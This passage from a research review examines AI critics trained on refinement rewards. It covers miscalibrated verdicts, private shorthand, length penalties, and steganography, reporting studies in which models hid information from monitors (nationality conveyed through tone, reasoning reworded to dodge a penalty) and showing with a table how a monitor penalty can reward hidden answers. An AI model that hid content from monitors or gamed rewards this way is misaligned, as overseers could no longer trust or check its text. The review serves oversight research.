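A simpler explanation is that the critic was poorly optimized. Its verdict affects a refinement reward only through the receiver's revision, which also depends on the rest of the critique and on luck, so the critic may have learned little about judging answers. Xi and colleagues favor a similar explanation, that rewards based on the receiver's answers encouraged the critic to make helpful suggestions but not to judge answers well.

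Their later results support this. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they compared two versions of their method that differed in the second stage of training. One version continued to reward true verdicts and kept the critic close to what it was after the first stage. It judged 82.8% of attempts correctly, and 48.6% of the resulting revisions were correct. Without these measures, the figures were 77.7% and 47.3%. If false verdicts had been the best way to steer the receiver, rewarding true ones should have led to fewer correct revisions.

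The two explanations are compatible. Poor optimization explains why the critics didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the lever explains which mistakes they made. If p is close to 0 or 1, all the rules in the table give the same verdict, so a critic that judges well has almost nothing to gain from a false one. A critic that is unsure has to guess, and the reward determines which way it guesses.

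One way to test this would be to train two critics with receivers that differ in how often they change right answers to wrong ones. If critics choose their verdicts for the effect on the receiver, the critic whose receiver makes this mistake more often should call more attempts correct, even when both critics see the same attempts. Poor optimization alone gives no reason to expect that difference.

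Either way, a person who trusts the verdicts is misled in a consistent direction. This is the closest to semantic drift that researchers have observed in a trained critic. In the "punk" example, the receiver learned a new meaning along with the sender, but here the receiver takes "correct" in its usual sense while the critic comes to write it on the wrong grounds.

A KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the critic already often writes "correct". If the reference model gives that verdict half the time, a critic that always gave it would add only ln 2, about 0.69, to the KL total. At the coefficient of 0.01 that Xi and colleagues used in their main experiments, the penalty would be about 0.007. An increase of less than one percentage point in the receiver's success rate would offset it.

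The distortion was modest in their main tests, though. On three sets of mathematics problems, they compared small critics trained on revisions alone with a critic given only supervised training. The overall accuracy of the verdicts changed by −3.5 to +2.8 percentage points. Most of the change seems to have come from making fewer mistakes of one kind and more of another, which the overall figure doesn't show.

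### Learning to leave right answers alone

CTRL's results suggest that much of what a critic learns from revisions is restraint. The table splits the 3.4 points that CTRL's critic gained from reinforcement learning on CodeContests between their two sources.

| Share of all problems | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong program repaired | 3.52% | 4.73% | 1.2 points |
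| Right program spoiled | 3.03% | 0.85% | 2.2 points |

Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from spoiling fewer correct programs. The critic could have achieved this by recognizing correct programs more reliably or by approving more programs, correct or not. Xie and colleagues measured its verdicts with the F1 score, which combines the share of verdicts of one kind that are right with the share of relevant cases they catch. During reinforcement learning, the score fell from 95.54 to 93.19 for one class of program and rose from 41.26 to 45.02 for the other. The verdicts shifted a little, as in Critique-RL, but became slightly better on average, so CTRL's critic seems to have learned something about when to leave a program alone.

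The alphabetizing task leaves more room for doubt. GPT-3's success rate was 63.7% without feedback, 38.9% with feedback from the critic before reinforcement learning, and 66.1% with feedback from the trained critic. A critic that always wrote "The list is correctly sorted" would have kept the rate at 63.7% if GPT-3 had accepted that feedback. About 25 of the 27 points gained through training could therefore have come from learning to interfere less, and only the last 2 or so required useful corrections. Both sample critiques that Akyürek and colleagues print for this task are accurate, but a critic that approved every list would have received almost as much reward.

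A critic's verdict can also be badly wrong while the receiver improves. Xi and colleagues tested their critics on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems that none of the critics had trained on. They used two receivers much stronger than those used in training.

| Critic's training | Verdicts right, reasoning model | Receiver's gain, reasoning model | Verdicts right, large model | Receiver's gain, large model |
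|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 24.4% | 8.1 points | 23.0% | 0.3 points |
| Refinement reward, PPO | 22.4% | 7.8 points | 21.4% | 0.4 points |
| Refinement reward, GRPO | 21.3% | 7.4 points | 21.1% | 0.1 points |
| Critique-RL | 51.1% | 8.8 points | 46.6% | 2.1 points |

The reasoning model, a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved 21.6% of the problems alone. The large model, with 72 billion weights, solved 21.4%. A critic that called every attempt correct would have been right at those same rates. The first three critics had almost exactly that accuracy, so they had probably come to approve nearly everything.

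The large model hardly improved with these critics, as one would expect if it kept the answers they approved. The reasoning model still gained 7 to 8 points, though some of that gain may come from a second attempt, since the model had only one attempt without a critic. The reasoning model's gain therefore had little to do with the critics' verdicts, and a person who relied on those verdicts would have been wrong more than three times in four.

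The refinement reward can't have caused most of this fault, because the supervised critic had almost the same one. More likely, all three critics had learned to judge easier problems and defaulted to approval on harder ones. The fault would look like drift to someone who examined only the critics trained on revisions.

### Advice that works on other models

If a critic had developed a code known only to the receiver it trained with, its critiques should fail with other receivers. CTRL's critic passes this test on CodeContests, where GPT-4o reached a 25.45% success rate after five revisions with CTRL's critiques, compared with 20.61% with its own.

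On LiveCodeBench, the pattern was different.

| Critic | Training receiver | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt | 30.54% | 32.32% |
| Untrained critic | 32.14% | 35.36% |
| CTRL's critic | 33.21% | 33.39% |

After training, the critic was slightly more useful to the receiver it trained with and less useful to GPT-4o. This is the pattern drift would produce, with GPT-4o in place of the human reader. But the percentages are consistent with a test of 112 problems repeated five times, so the two critics differ by about one problem for the training receiver and two for GPT-4o, which could easily be chance. Averaged over all three programming benchmarks, CTRL's critic was still the best for GPT-4o, so an average can hide a loss on one benchmark.

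Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, tested transfer more widely. They used GRPO to train small open models, called advisors, to write advice for a larger model that they could reach only through its public interface. The reward depended on how well the larger model did with the advice. For tax problems, the advisor worked as a critic, commenting on the larger model's attempt before the larger model revised it. In most of the other tasks, the advice came before any attempt.

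| Task | Model used in training, alone → advised | Stronger model, alone → advised |
|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations (correct) | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8% → 76.8% | GPT-5.2: 67.2% → 85.6% |
| Software repair (steps, fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 → 26.3 |
| Translation from Kalamang (chrF score) | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 |

(Kalamang is a language with very few speakers, and chrF measures how closely a translation's characters match those of a reference.)

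The striking tax result comes from only 25 problems, all from the easiest level of the benchmark, so GPT-5.2's improvement amounts to between four and five problems. GPT-5.2 also had two attempts at each problem with the advisor but only one without it. A second attempt doesn't always help, though, since an untrained advisor reduced GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy to 52.0%. Training evidently taught the advisor something that helped both models.

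Asawa and colleagues conclude from such transfer that the advice is interpretable. They reason that a model with no part in the training has no access to a private code, so it must have understood ordinary language. Transfer does count against a code shared by only two models. But it doesn't show that the advice is ordinary language, because garbled prompts also work on models that had no part in producing them, as described earlier.

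The advice itself is better evidence. In one test, the advisor had to work out how long a review each of several users wanted. Before training, it wrongly described Matei, who wanted 10 words, as liking detailed analysis, and recommended 500 to 600 words about *Frankenstein*. After training, it recommended "about 8-10 words" and gave an example. For a user who wanted 1,000 words, it recommended 1,000. A person could easily follow the later advice and would learn more about the users from it.

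But advice transferred less well on this task than on some others. With advice, GPT-4o mini, the model the advisor trained with, scored 0.94 out of 1, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.433 to 0.836. GPT-5 also scored lower than GPT-4o mini, which Asawa and colleagues attribute to the advice being tailored to draw the desired response from GPT-4o mini.

The example for Matei suggests how this could happen in plain English. The score was

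score = 1 / (1 + |actual length − preferred length| / preferred length)

so a review of 12 words for a reader who wants 10 earns 0.83. If GPT-4o mini tends to write a little more than it's asked for, an advisor earns more by requesting 8 to 10 words than by requesting exactly 10. The number in the advice then reflects both the user's taste and the model's habit. GPT-5, with a different habit, would miss the target, and a person would infer a slightly wrong preference.

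This would be a mild case of pragmatic drift, though one example can't establish it. The advised model also did better than a model whose prompt listed every user's true preference. Tailored requests may work better than plain facts, or the difference may arise because the second model had to find the right user in the list and apply the right entry.

### Advice fitted to one receiver

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of fit directly. They trained three critics from the same starting model in the same way, each with a different receiver. All three then wrote critiques for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B revised its responses, and a judge model that couldn't see the critiques kept the revisions it preferred to the originals. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to write first responses more like those revisions and scored its responses on WritingBench, a test of creative and practical writing.

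| Source of critiques | Qwen3-8B's final score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.33 | |
| Critic trained with Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 | 2.29 |
| Critic trained with Qwen3-4B | 75.08 | 2.75 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion weights | 75.41 | 3.08 |
| Critic trained with Qwen3-8B | 75.96 | 3.63 |

The matched critic produced the largest gain and was the only small critic to outdo the much larger untrained one. Matching the critic to the receiver therefore mattered about as much as a fifteenfold difference in size. But the critics trained with other receivers produced 63% and 76% of the matched critic's gain, so most of what they had learned wasn't specific to one model.

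The measure is also indirect, because it doesn't score the revisions that Qwen3-8B wrote after reading each critique. The judge's selection and another round of training came in between, and either could enlarge or reduce the differences between critics. The two other receivers were also smaller, so their critics may have learned to give simpler advice. Training a critic with a different receiver of the same ability would separate the effect of fit from the effect of ability.

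A critic's feedback can suit the receiving model without becoming harder to read. Kim and colleagues compared two untrained critics, one with 8 billion weights and one with 32 billion, on the same martial-arts story. The smaller critic proposed a few separate changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role. The larger critic proposed a redesign that would tie together the story's symbols, motives, climax and ending. A judge model rated the larger critic's feedback higher for quality, at 9.00 out of 10 against 8.33, but the receiver carried out much less of it, scoring 3.50 against 8.75 for following the critique.

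The paper calls this a reachability gap, meaning that the advice was good but required more than the receiver could do in one revision. A critic trained with that receiver would learn to suggest smaller changes, much as a teacher does for a beginner. Any other reader can still understand this advice, though an expert writer might find it less valuable than the redesign because it is less ambitious.

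A critic's fit to its receiving model is a problem for overseers only if it changes what the critic's words convey. "Add a rival" suits a weak reviser because of what it asks for. "The loop starts at n − k + 1" works on a receiver that changes any number mentioned in the feedback, an association that other readers may lack. Both critics would lose some of their benefit with a new receiver, so that loss doesn't show which kind of fit a critic has. If a person reworded the critiques without changing their claims, the first kind of advice should keep its effect, but the second might lose it.

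Kim and colleagues also ran controls that narrow down what their critic could have learned. They gave Qwen3-8B different feedback on the same first responses and scored its revisions without further training.

| Feedback | Gain over the first response |
|---|---|
| No critique, second attempt | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every response | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different response | 0.55 |
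| The trained critic's critique of this response | 2.78 |

Qwen3-8B did worse with critiques written for other responses than with no critique at all, so the critic's success depended on something specific to each response. If the critic had found a phrase that made Qwen3-8B write better whatever the task, those critiques would have contained it too, and would have helped. The result therefore rules out a universal trigger as the main source of the gain, but it doesn't rule out a code that varied with the response.

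Another reason such a code is unlikely here is that the judge behind TAIScore also read the critiques. A second judge, from a different company, rescored 800 examples from untrained models. For 89.5% of the writing tasks, the two judges had at least one top-rated critique in common, so the reward didn't depend much on one judge's peculiarities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a critic can fit its receiver while its feedback stays meaningful to other models. It is weaker evidence about critics that earn their whole reward from revisions.

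### Critics that change along with the receiver

It is harder to keep a critic's feedback suited to the receiver when the receiver keeps learning. Kim and colleagues alternated three rounds of training for the critic with three for the receiver, which raised Qwen3-8B's score from 75.96 to 76.72. On a sample of 50 writing tasks, people preferred this version's responses to those of the single-round version by 36 to 5, with 8 ties. They did not evaluate the feedback that led to those responses.

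This is a limited form of co-training. The receiver trained on pairs of responses, each an original and its improved revision, but not on the critiques. It could therefore learn to write better, but it got no direct practice in interpreting critiques, so the critic had little opportunity to establish a new signal such as "vex 7 7 oblong".

ECHO, the method of Li and colleagues, does provide that practice. An agent (a model that takes a series of actions, for instance in an online shop) makes a first attempt at a task. The critic sees the attempt and its score and writes several diagnoses. The agent tries again after reading each one. If a diagnosis leads to a better score than the others, training makes the critic more likely to write it and the agent more likely to act as it did after reading it. The same update could therefore strengthen both the critic's use of a new convention and the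 agent's response to it.

The agent also reads the diagnosis with the original task but without its first attempt, so it can learn about that attempt only from the critic's text. This critic therefore has more to convey than CTRL's, whose receiver can see its earlier program. That could favor full explanations, because the agent needs the facts, or dense shorthand, because the agent can learn to interpret it.

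ECHO improved results on all four of its benchmarks, which cover online shopping, household tasks, simulated science experiments and web research. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, the average score was 77.85, compared with 70.57 for ordinary reinforcement learning without a critic. The largest improvement was in web research, from 33.25 to 47.25. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, the average rose from 74.14 to 79.03.

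These scores measure the agent's success, so they would be just as high if the diagnoses had become a private language. A KL penalty applies to both models and would discourage obvious gibberish. But ECHO combines the conditions most favorable to drift, because the critic's reward depends only on improvement and the agent learns to respond to whatever the critic writes.

Li and colleagues train the critic and the agent together to avoid the stale feedback described earlier. A critic that keeps up with the agent must change what it writes, and some of that change is desirable. Early in training, an agent may need feedback that it searched for the wrong product, and later that it overlooked one condition in the description.

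This makes drift harder to detect under co-training. If the agent from before co-training did poorly with the final critic's diagnoses, they might rely on a convention it had never learned, or they might be plain advice too advanced for it. A capable person who had taken no part in the training could tell which. If that person could understand the diagnoses and act on them, the early agent had lacked skill. Failure by someone who knew the task well would be the first real sign of a private language.

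## Terse feedback and private shorthand

ECHO's agent could in principle learn to read a dense shorthand, but training alone doesn't shorten messages. When two models invent or adapt a code and aren't penalized for extra symbols, their messages tend to get longer.

*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with two small networks that started without any language. The speaker saw one of 1,000 inputs and sent a message of up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40. The listener had to identify the input from that message. Some inputs came up far more often than others, as words do. In human languages, frequent words tend to be short (Zipf's law of abbreviation), but the networks instead gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages. Weighted by use, the average message had 29.40 symbols, compared with 3.68 for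 common English words.

The speaker was not penalized for extra symbols, and the listener could tell long messages apart more easily, even before any training. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty for length, the average message length fell to 7.22 and frequent inputs got shorter messages. When the penalty was too large, the networks never found a code that worked. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of such simulations, reports that later agents also followed Zipf's law once researchers gave them a bias toward efficiency. Lee and colleagues had to cap message length even for a sender that had started from real English.

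Like the unpenalized speaker, a critic trained only on revisions isn't penalized for adding another sentence, and that sentence might help the receiver. Its feedback is therefore more likely to be long than terse.

### The price of a token

Designers can add the missing pressure toward brevity by penalizing each token, capping the length of the output or limiting how much text the receiver can take in. The reward for Xu and colleagues' sarcasm critic has no length term, but such terms are common in training models to reason, where long outputs are slow and expensive. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a simple cutoff as its length penalty and reduced output by over 70% without losing accuracy. In an experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a penalty of 0.005 per token cut a small model's solutions to school mathematics problems from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, but its accuracy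 fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

Suppose that a critic can write a 120-token explanation, after which the receiver succeeds 62% of the time, or a 6-token cue, after which it succeeds 60% of the time. With a price of λ per token, the critic's expected rewards are

explanation: 0.62 − 120λ

cue: 0.60 − 6λ

These are equal when 114λ = 0.02, so the cue scores higher whenever the penalty λ is above about 0.000175 per token. The published penalty is 0.005, nearly 29 times as high. At that level, the explanation would have to raise the receiver's success by 57 percentage points more than the cue did to offset its extra length.

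A KL penalty can limit the critic's use of the cue if the reference model rarely produces it. By the formula derived earlier, the two rewards in this example multiply the reference model's odds of the cue by exp[(114λ − 0.02)/β]. The last column of the table uses β = 0.04, the value in the *Selective Latent Thinking* experiment.

| Price per token | Explanation's reward | Cue's reward | Change in the odds of the cue |
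|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.620 | 0.600 | × 0.6 |
| 0.000175 | 0.599 | 0.599 | × 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.594 | × 10 |
| 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.570 | × 940,000 |

At the highest penalty, a cue that the reference model writes once for every million explanations would become about as common as the explanation. With the same β, a penalty of 0.001 would easily keep the cue rare.

GRPO can make even a tiny length penalty matter. Normally, a group in which every critique succeeds gives the critic no training signal. With a token penalty, the scores differ slightly by length, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies that difference. If a group has two successful critiques, one with 120 tokens and one with 6, the longer gets an advantage of −1 and the shorter +1, whether the penalty is 0.005 or a millionth of that. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*,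 left out the division for this reason when they trained a model with a length penalty. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, instead filters out, before taking length into account, groups whose attempts all got the same task reward.

*FrogNano* also uses a gentler length penalty. A successful attempt of n tokens earns 1 if n is at most N, and 1 − α ln(n/N) beyond that, where α sets the strength of the penalty. If N were 150 for a critic, neither critique in the example would be penalized, and the explanation would score higher. A cap of 100 tokens would cut the explanation off.

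### What a person loses when feedback gets shorter

Often a person loses nothing, because much of what models write is padding. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, trained a language model to hold short conversations with a copy of itself. On multiple-choice science questions, one copy was the solver and the other the critic. On questions about facts from several documents, each copy saw only part of the material. The researchers sampled many conversations, scored them and trained the model on the best. The score was

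task result − λ_token · (tokens / tokens in the longest sample) + λ_loss / loss

where the loss is high when the original model finds the conversation improbable. The last term therefore rewards ordinary language, and Chen and colleagues included it to keep the messages readable. They also trained versions without one term or the other.

| Score used in training | Science: correct | Science: tokens | Documents: answer score | Documents: tokens |
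|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 77.1% | 88 | 74.2 | 55 |
| No token price | 76.9% | 355 | 63.5 | 220 |
| No readability term | 76.3% | 63 | 66.7 | 38 |

On the science questions, the token penalty cut the text by three-quarters with no loss of accuracy. Its effect on the document questions was less consistent. Under another training method, the answer score was 6.8 points higher without the penalty. Removing the readability term cut only 17 to 25 more tokens, and the answer score on the document questions fell by 7.5 points.

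In one example, agents were asked which of two films came out later. An agent trained with all three terms wrote the name of its film and the release date. An agent trained without the readability term wrote just "1968" and an answer. Only someone with that agent's documents could work out which film the date belonged to.

In a science example, the solver had to choose the event that changes the Earth's surface most slowly. The critic trained with all three terms rejected "volcano", advised looking for a force that acts constantly, and suggested wind. The critic trained without the readability term wrote "Consider geological events." The solver then chose the volcano, and the critic approved. This shorter critique is easy to read, but it omits the advice that would have helped, which was to look for a constant force. Chen and colleagues also report that without the readability term, the solver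 explained less of its reasoning, which made its errors harder for the critic to find.

In these cases brevity hurt the receiving model as well, so a reward for correct answers would discourage it. A person is worse off than the model only when the model can recover what the short message leaves out and the person can't. Whether the person can depends on the kind of shorthand. The next table shows invented critiques of the earlier program, which averages the last k readings but starts its loop one position too late.

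| Critique | How its meaning is fixed | What a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Off by one, start at n − k." | Ordinary usage | Some knowledge of programming |
| "L+1" | A glossary: "the loop starts one position too late" | The glossary |
| "oblong" | In co-training, the receiver came to start loops earlier after reading it | A record of how the models use the word |

A programmer can easily understand an abbreviation such as "Off by one", though it gives no reason that the programmer could check. Shorthand with a glossary takes some study but may then save time. A word whose meaning depends on the models' shared history has no glossary, because the models never had to write the meaning down. Researchers could try to write one by watching what the receiver does after each signal. They could check an entry by replacing the signal with its plain-language meaning and seeing whether the receiver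 still makes the same repair. The example "Mike has a hat" suggests how hard this could be.

Reader gain can distinguish these cases if people try the task twice, on different programs, first without a glossary and then with one. If their gain is low at first and recovers with the glossary, the critic has adopted a notation that people can learn. (A designer could also limit the critic to a vocabulary that people had certified in advance.)

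### Notations that models invent

In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) deliberately had models create shorthand that comes with a glossary. They gave a model solved problems and asked it to invent a compact notation for solving similar ones. A card for each notation listed its symbols, grammar and rules, and recorded how well it had worked. The model tried the notations on new problems. The researchers selected the correct, short answers, and the model used them to write improved notations. The best notations carried over unchanged to the next generation, and the final tests used the fifth.

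To solve a new problem, the model picks one or more notations, reads their cards and reasons in them. On hard problems it can work in several rounds, with text in one notation serving as input for the next. The model's weights never change, so its only information about a notation comes from the card and its original training.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

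| Problems | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Invented notations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 60.2%, 276 tokens | 60.4%, 96 tokens |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 49.1%, 1,085 tokens | 47.7%, 228 tokens |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 87.2%, 878 tokens | 86.8%, 257 tokens |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 46.1%, 4,234 tokens | 43.7%, 2,361 tokens |

On the first three sets, the notations cut token use by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The savings were smaller on the hardest problems. These counts leave out the cards, which are 500 to 2,000 tokens each, but a system can store a card once and reuse it with little overhead. In a separate comparison that allowed for this, ordinary reasoning used 890 tokens on mathematics and the notations used 283.

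A glossary may still not capture everything that makes a notation work. Qwen3-8B solved 81.8% of the MATH-500 problems with notations invented by the smaller Qwen3-4B, 5 points fewer than with its own. Qwen3-4B, though the weaker model, solved 83.2% with those same notations. The same happened on GPQA and on school mathematics. Pei and colleagues call this a "dialect mismatch". Qwen3-8B also wrote less when it used the borrowed notations, so it may simply have reasoned too briefly. The mismatch isn't universal, since two much larger models used Qwen3-8B's notations with almost no loss of accuracy.

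Nobody has tested whether people can follow these notations with the cards in hand. Pei and colleagues warn that compact symbolic reasoning may be harder for people to audit than ordinary language, and they propose having a smaller model write a readable explanation alongside it. That helps only if the explanation matches the shorthand, and translation can introduce errors. The researchers also caution that even the symbolic reasoning isn't guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its answer.

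### Ordinary English under pressure

A penalty on tokens could make a critic's English denser long before the critic invents symbols. Clark and colleagues looked for signs of this in conversations, coding sessions and essays by 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. They counted features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty, such as rare word combinations, stacks of nouns, clauses that omit an optional "that", and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take a living subject. An example of the last, from a coding session, is "is_file() swallows that and returns False".

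In essays on the same topics, all nine leading models used rare combinations and these lifeless subjects more often than students did. The researchers also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. Most of the difficult features became rarer, so the same points could have been made more simply. Machine translation tends to simplify any text, but writing by two older Llama models changed much less. In another model, Olmo, the effects were weakest in the base version, stronger in the version trained to follow instructions, and strongest in the version trained to reason.

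Clark and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct mathematics and code, together with limited space for text, lead models to write densely rather than clearly. They couldn't observe the leading models' training, so they tested the idea on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They used GRPO to train it to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most of these sentences could be shortened by one token, for example by writing "the book the professor wrote" instead of "the book that the professor wrote", and both versions counted as correct.

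Without a KL penalty, every length penalty tested, from 0.01 to 0.1 per token, made the model omit the optional "that" more than 98% of the time. People include or omit it depending on the context. The habit spread to optional-"that" constructions not used in training, but hardly any further. Of four unrelated choices between a longer and a shorter form, the length penalty affected only one, and only without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty (β = 0.04), the model still moved toward the short forms, but more gradually.

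The runs with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty are just as relevant to critics, because they show passive drift in a real system. The two wordings earned the same reward, and the model's final preference for the short form ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed.

A missing "that" is a minor loss, and these experiments counted text features without testing readers. They also don't show that the trend must continue. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features. For AI critics, the result is best taken as evidence that a length penalty can change a model's phrasing even when nobody asks it to be brief.

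### Messages without words

In the extreme case, models communicate without text. *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffMAS, a system in which several copies of a model work on a problem in turn. Each copy adds to a shared key-value cache, and only the last one writes an answer. The cache holds the numbers that a model computes for the text it has processed and uses to generate the next token. Training on correct answers adjusts a small set of added weights, so the system can learn how to use the cache's contents.

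With Qwen3-8B, DiffMAS solved 76.7% of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Copies of the model that wrote to each other in text solved 50.0%, the same as a single copy. Much of this 8-problem difference seems to come from training, because copies that exchanged internal states without training solved 56.7%. On a set of elementary science questions, DiffMAS was only 1.6 points ahead of the text-based system.

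A critic could pass on its diagnosis in the same way. Its feedback might be very useful to the receiver, but it would contain no text for a person to read or for a KL penalty or fluency reward to act on. An overseer would have to rely on a translation of the cache into language and would need an independent way to check it.

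## Hidden content in fluent critiques

Steganography means carrying information in a message that looks ordinary to a reader who doesn't know the information is there. A critic's feedback could read well, and even be correct, while part of its effect on the receiving model came from something people don't notice. This would be harder to detect than feedback sent as a cache of numbers, because an overseer who receives only numbers at least knows that something is missing. Nobody has reported such an effect in a critic trained on a refinement reward, though hardly anyone has looked.

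Most of the drift described so far is easier to spot than hidden content. A reader can see that "loop loop start early early one" is garbled and reject the critique. The closest example to hidden content in the earlier experiments was "Mike has a hat", a true and fluent sentence that helped the listener choose a picture but did not help people.

### Hiding without intent

In the classic example of steganography, two prisoners plan an escape in messages that a warden reads, and they mean to deceive him. An AI critic can hide signals in its feedback without intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces any feature of the text that tends to come before a good revision, even if nobody chose that feature as a signal.

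In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found a model passing hidden information through its own summaries. The model summarized invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one after reading only its summary. In the training data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while their finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the second model almost never penalized the summaries, yet the decisions earned more reward than finances alone could explain. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The summaries had conveyed nationality, largely through their tone, although nobody had told the model to hide anything.

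A critic that intends to hide content might behave differently if it recognizes a test, but an unintentional habit that training selected should also appear in tests that resemble the training tasks.

### Three conditions for hidden content

Training is likely to favor hidden content in a critic only under three conditions:

1. The critic knows something useful that the receiver lacks.
2. The receiver can act on this information without an open statement of it.
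3. An open statement would earn no more reward, or the critic rarely makes one for some other reason.

Critics differ in how much information they have beyond what their receivers see. During reinforcement learning, CTRL's critic sees the same problem and program as the receiver, so it can add only what it infers from them. ECHO's critic also gets the official score of the agent's attempt, and Li and colleagues instruct it to base its suggestions strictly on that information.

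An answer key gives a critic the largest advantage. *SocraticPO* (2026), which trains a student model with guidance from a teacher model, reports that teachers with the answer may leak hints specific to the solution even when their instructions forbid it. Giving the teacher the answer also made the student worse in most cases. In an audit for *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, a judge model found leaks in at most 5% of teachers' responses, and the fewest when teachers had no answer, though it may have missed some.

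### When a penalty rewards hiding

With a plain refinement reward, a critic normally gains no extra reward by hiding information in its feedback. The receiver is at least as likely to interpret an open statement correctly as a hidden one, so the open statement should earn at least as much. Consistent with this, the AI tutors described earlier usually gave the solution away openly when nothing discouraged it.

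A penalty can change this. Suppose a critic knows the answer to a problem and loses λ whenever a monitoring model objects to its critique. The success and objection rates in this table are invented.

| Critique | Receiver succeeds | Monitor objects | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Reward, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 90% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.425 | −2.90 |
| Hides the answer | 70% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.50 |
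| Ordinary feedback without the answer | 60% | 2% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Without a penalty, the open statement earns the highest reward. With a penalty λ between about 0.22 and 3.3, the hidden answer does. Ordinary feedback becomes the best choice only at higher penalties, because the monitor flags hidden answers slightly more often than it flags ordinary feedback. If it never flagged hidden answers, no penalty would make ordinary feedback the best choice. A penalty on unreadable text creates a similar incentive, because it lowers the reward for a garbled signal but not for a fluent critique with the same hidden content.

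Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues rewarded models for success on a task and penalized them for certain wording in their reasoning (*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, 2025). The models learned to avoid that wording while expressing the same information in another form.

The tutors trained by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues were also penalized for giving away answers. At the highest penalty setting, a judge found that the tutor gave away the answer in only 5.4% of conversations. The student's success rate still rose by 21.2 percentage points, almost twice the improvement with the untrained tutor. Better teaching is the most likely explanation, since a separate scoring model also rated the tutor's teaching much higher, but some of the improvement could have come from leaks the judge missed.

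Hidden content can also arise without a penalty if the critic already tends not to say something openly. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of their penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still conveyed nationality through the summary without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that the model avoided the subject even before training and so rarely received the reward for mentioning it. CTRL's instruction not to give direct solutions could conceivably have a similar effect on a critic that had the solution.

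### What a frozen receiver can decode

A frozen receiver may already respond to features of a text that human readers overlook. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each summary according to the decision a frozen model made after reading it, which closely resembles a refinement reward. The summarizing model quickly learned to sway the frozen model through tone.

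So the second condition can hold for a frozen receiver, but the information in this case was very simple. A favorable or unfavorable tone can push a reader toward one of two decisions, but it can't show which line of a program is wrong, which is the kind of detail a critique usually has to convey.

A more elaborate code seems to require a reader that also learns. In the original experiment, the same model wrote the summaries and made the decisions. Early in training, a frozen model given those summaries did only a little worse than the trained model. Later, the trained model got better at extracting nationality from its own summaries, while the frozen model's performance fell. The same could happen if a critic and receiver were trained together.

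In subliminal learning, a model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a second model picks up the trait by training on them. A frozen receiver never trains on critiques, so they can't pass traits to it this way. The effect may also be rare in receivers that do learn. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

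Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models readily learn to pass hidden messages but find it much harder to learn to reason in hidden form. That difficulty offers little protection against hidden content in critiques, because a critic only has to pass on a message.

### The steganographic gap

Traditional methods of detecting steganography compare a suspicious message with a sample of messages known to be innocent. No such sample exists for a language model's writing, because what counts as normal varies with the model and its training. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, therefore compare what the receiver can do with a message to what a Sentinel can do with it. The Sentinel is a trusted reader of similar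 ability who doesn't know the code.

Let X be what a reader has without the message, such as a problem and a faulty program. Z is the message and Y is the correct result. A decoder d turns the available information into a response, and V is the set of decoders within a reader's reach, given its knowledge and computing power. A utility function u scores the response. The best average scores the reader can achieve without and with the message are

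U_V(Y | X) = max over d in V of E[ u(Y, d(X)) ]

U_V(Y | X, Z) = max over d in V of E[ u(Y, d(X, Z)) ]

The message's usable information for that reader is the improvement:

I_V = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

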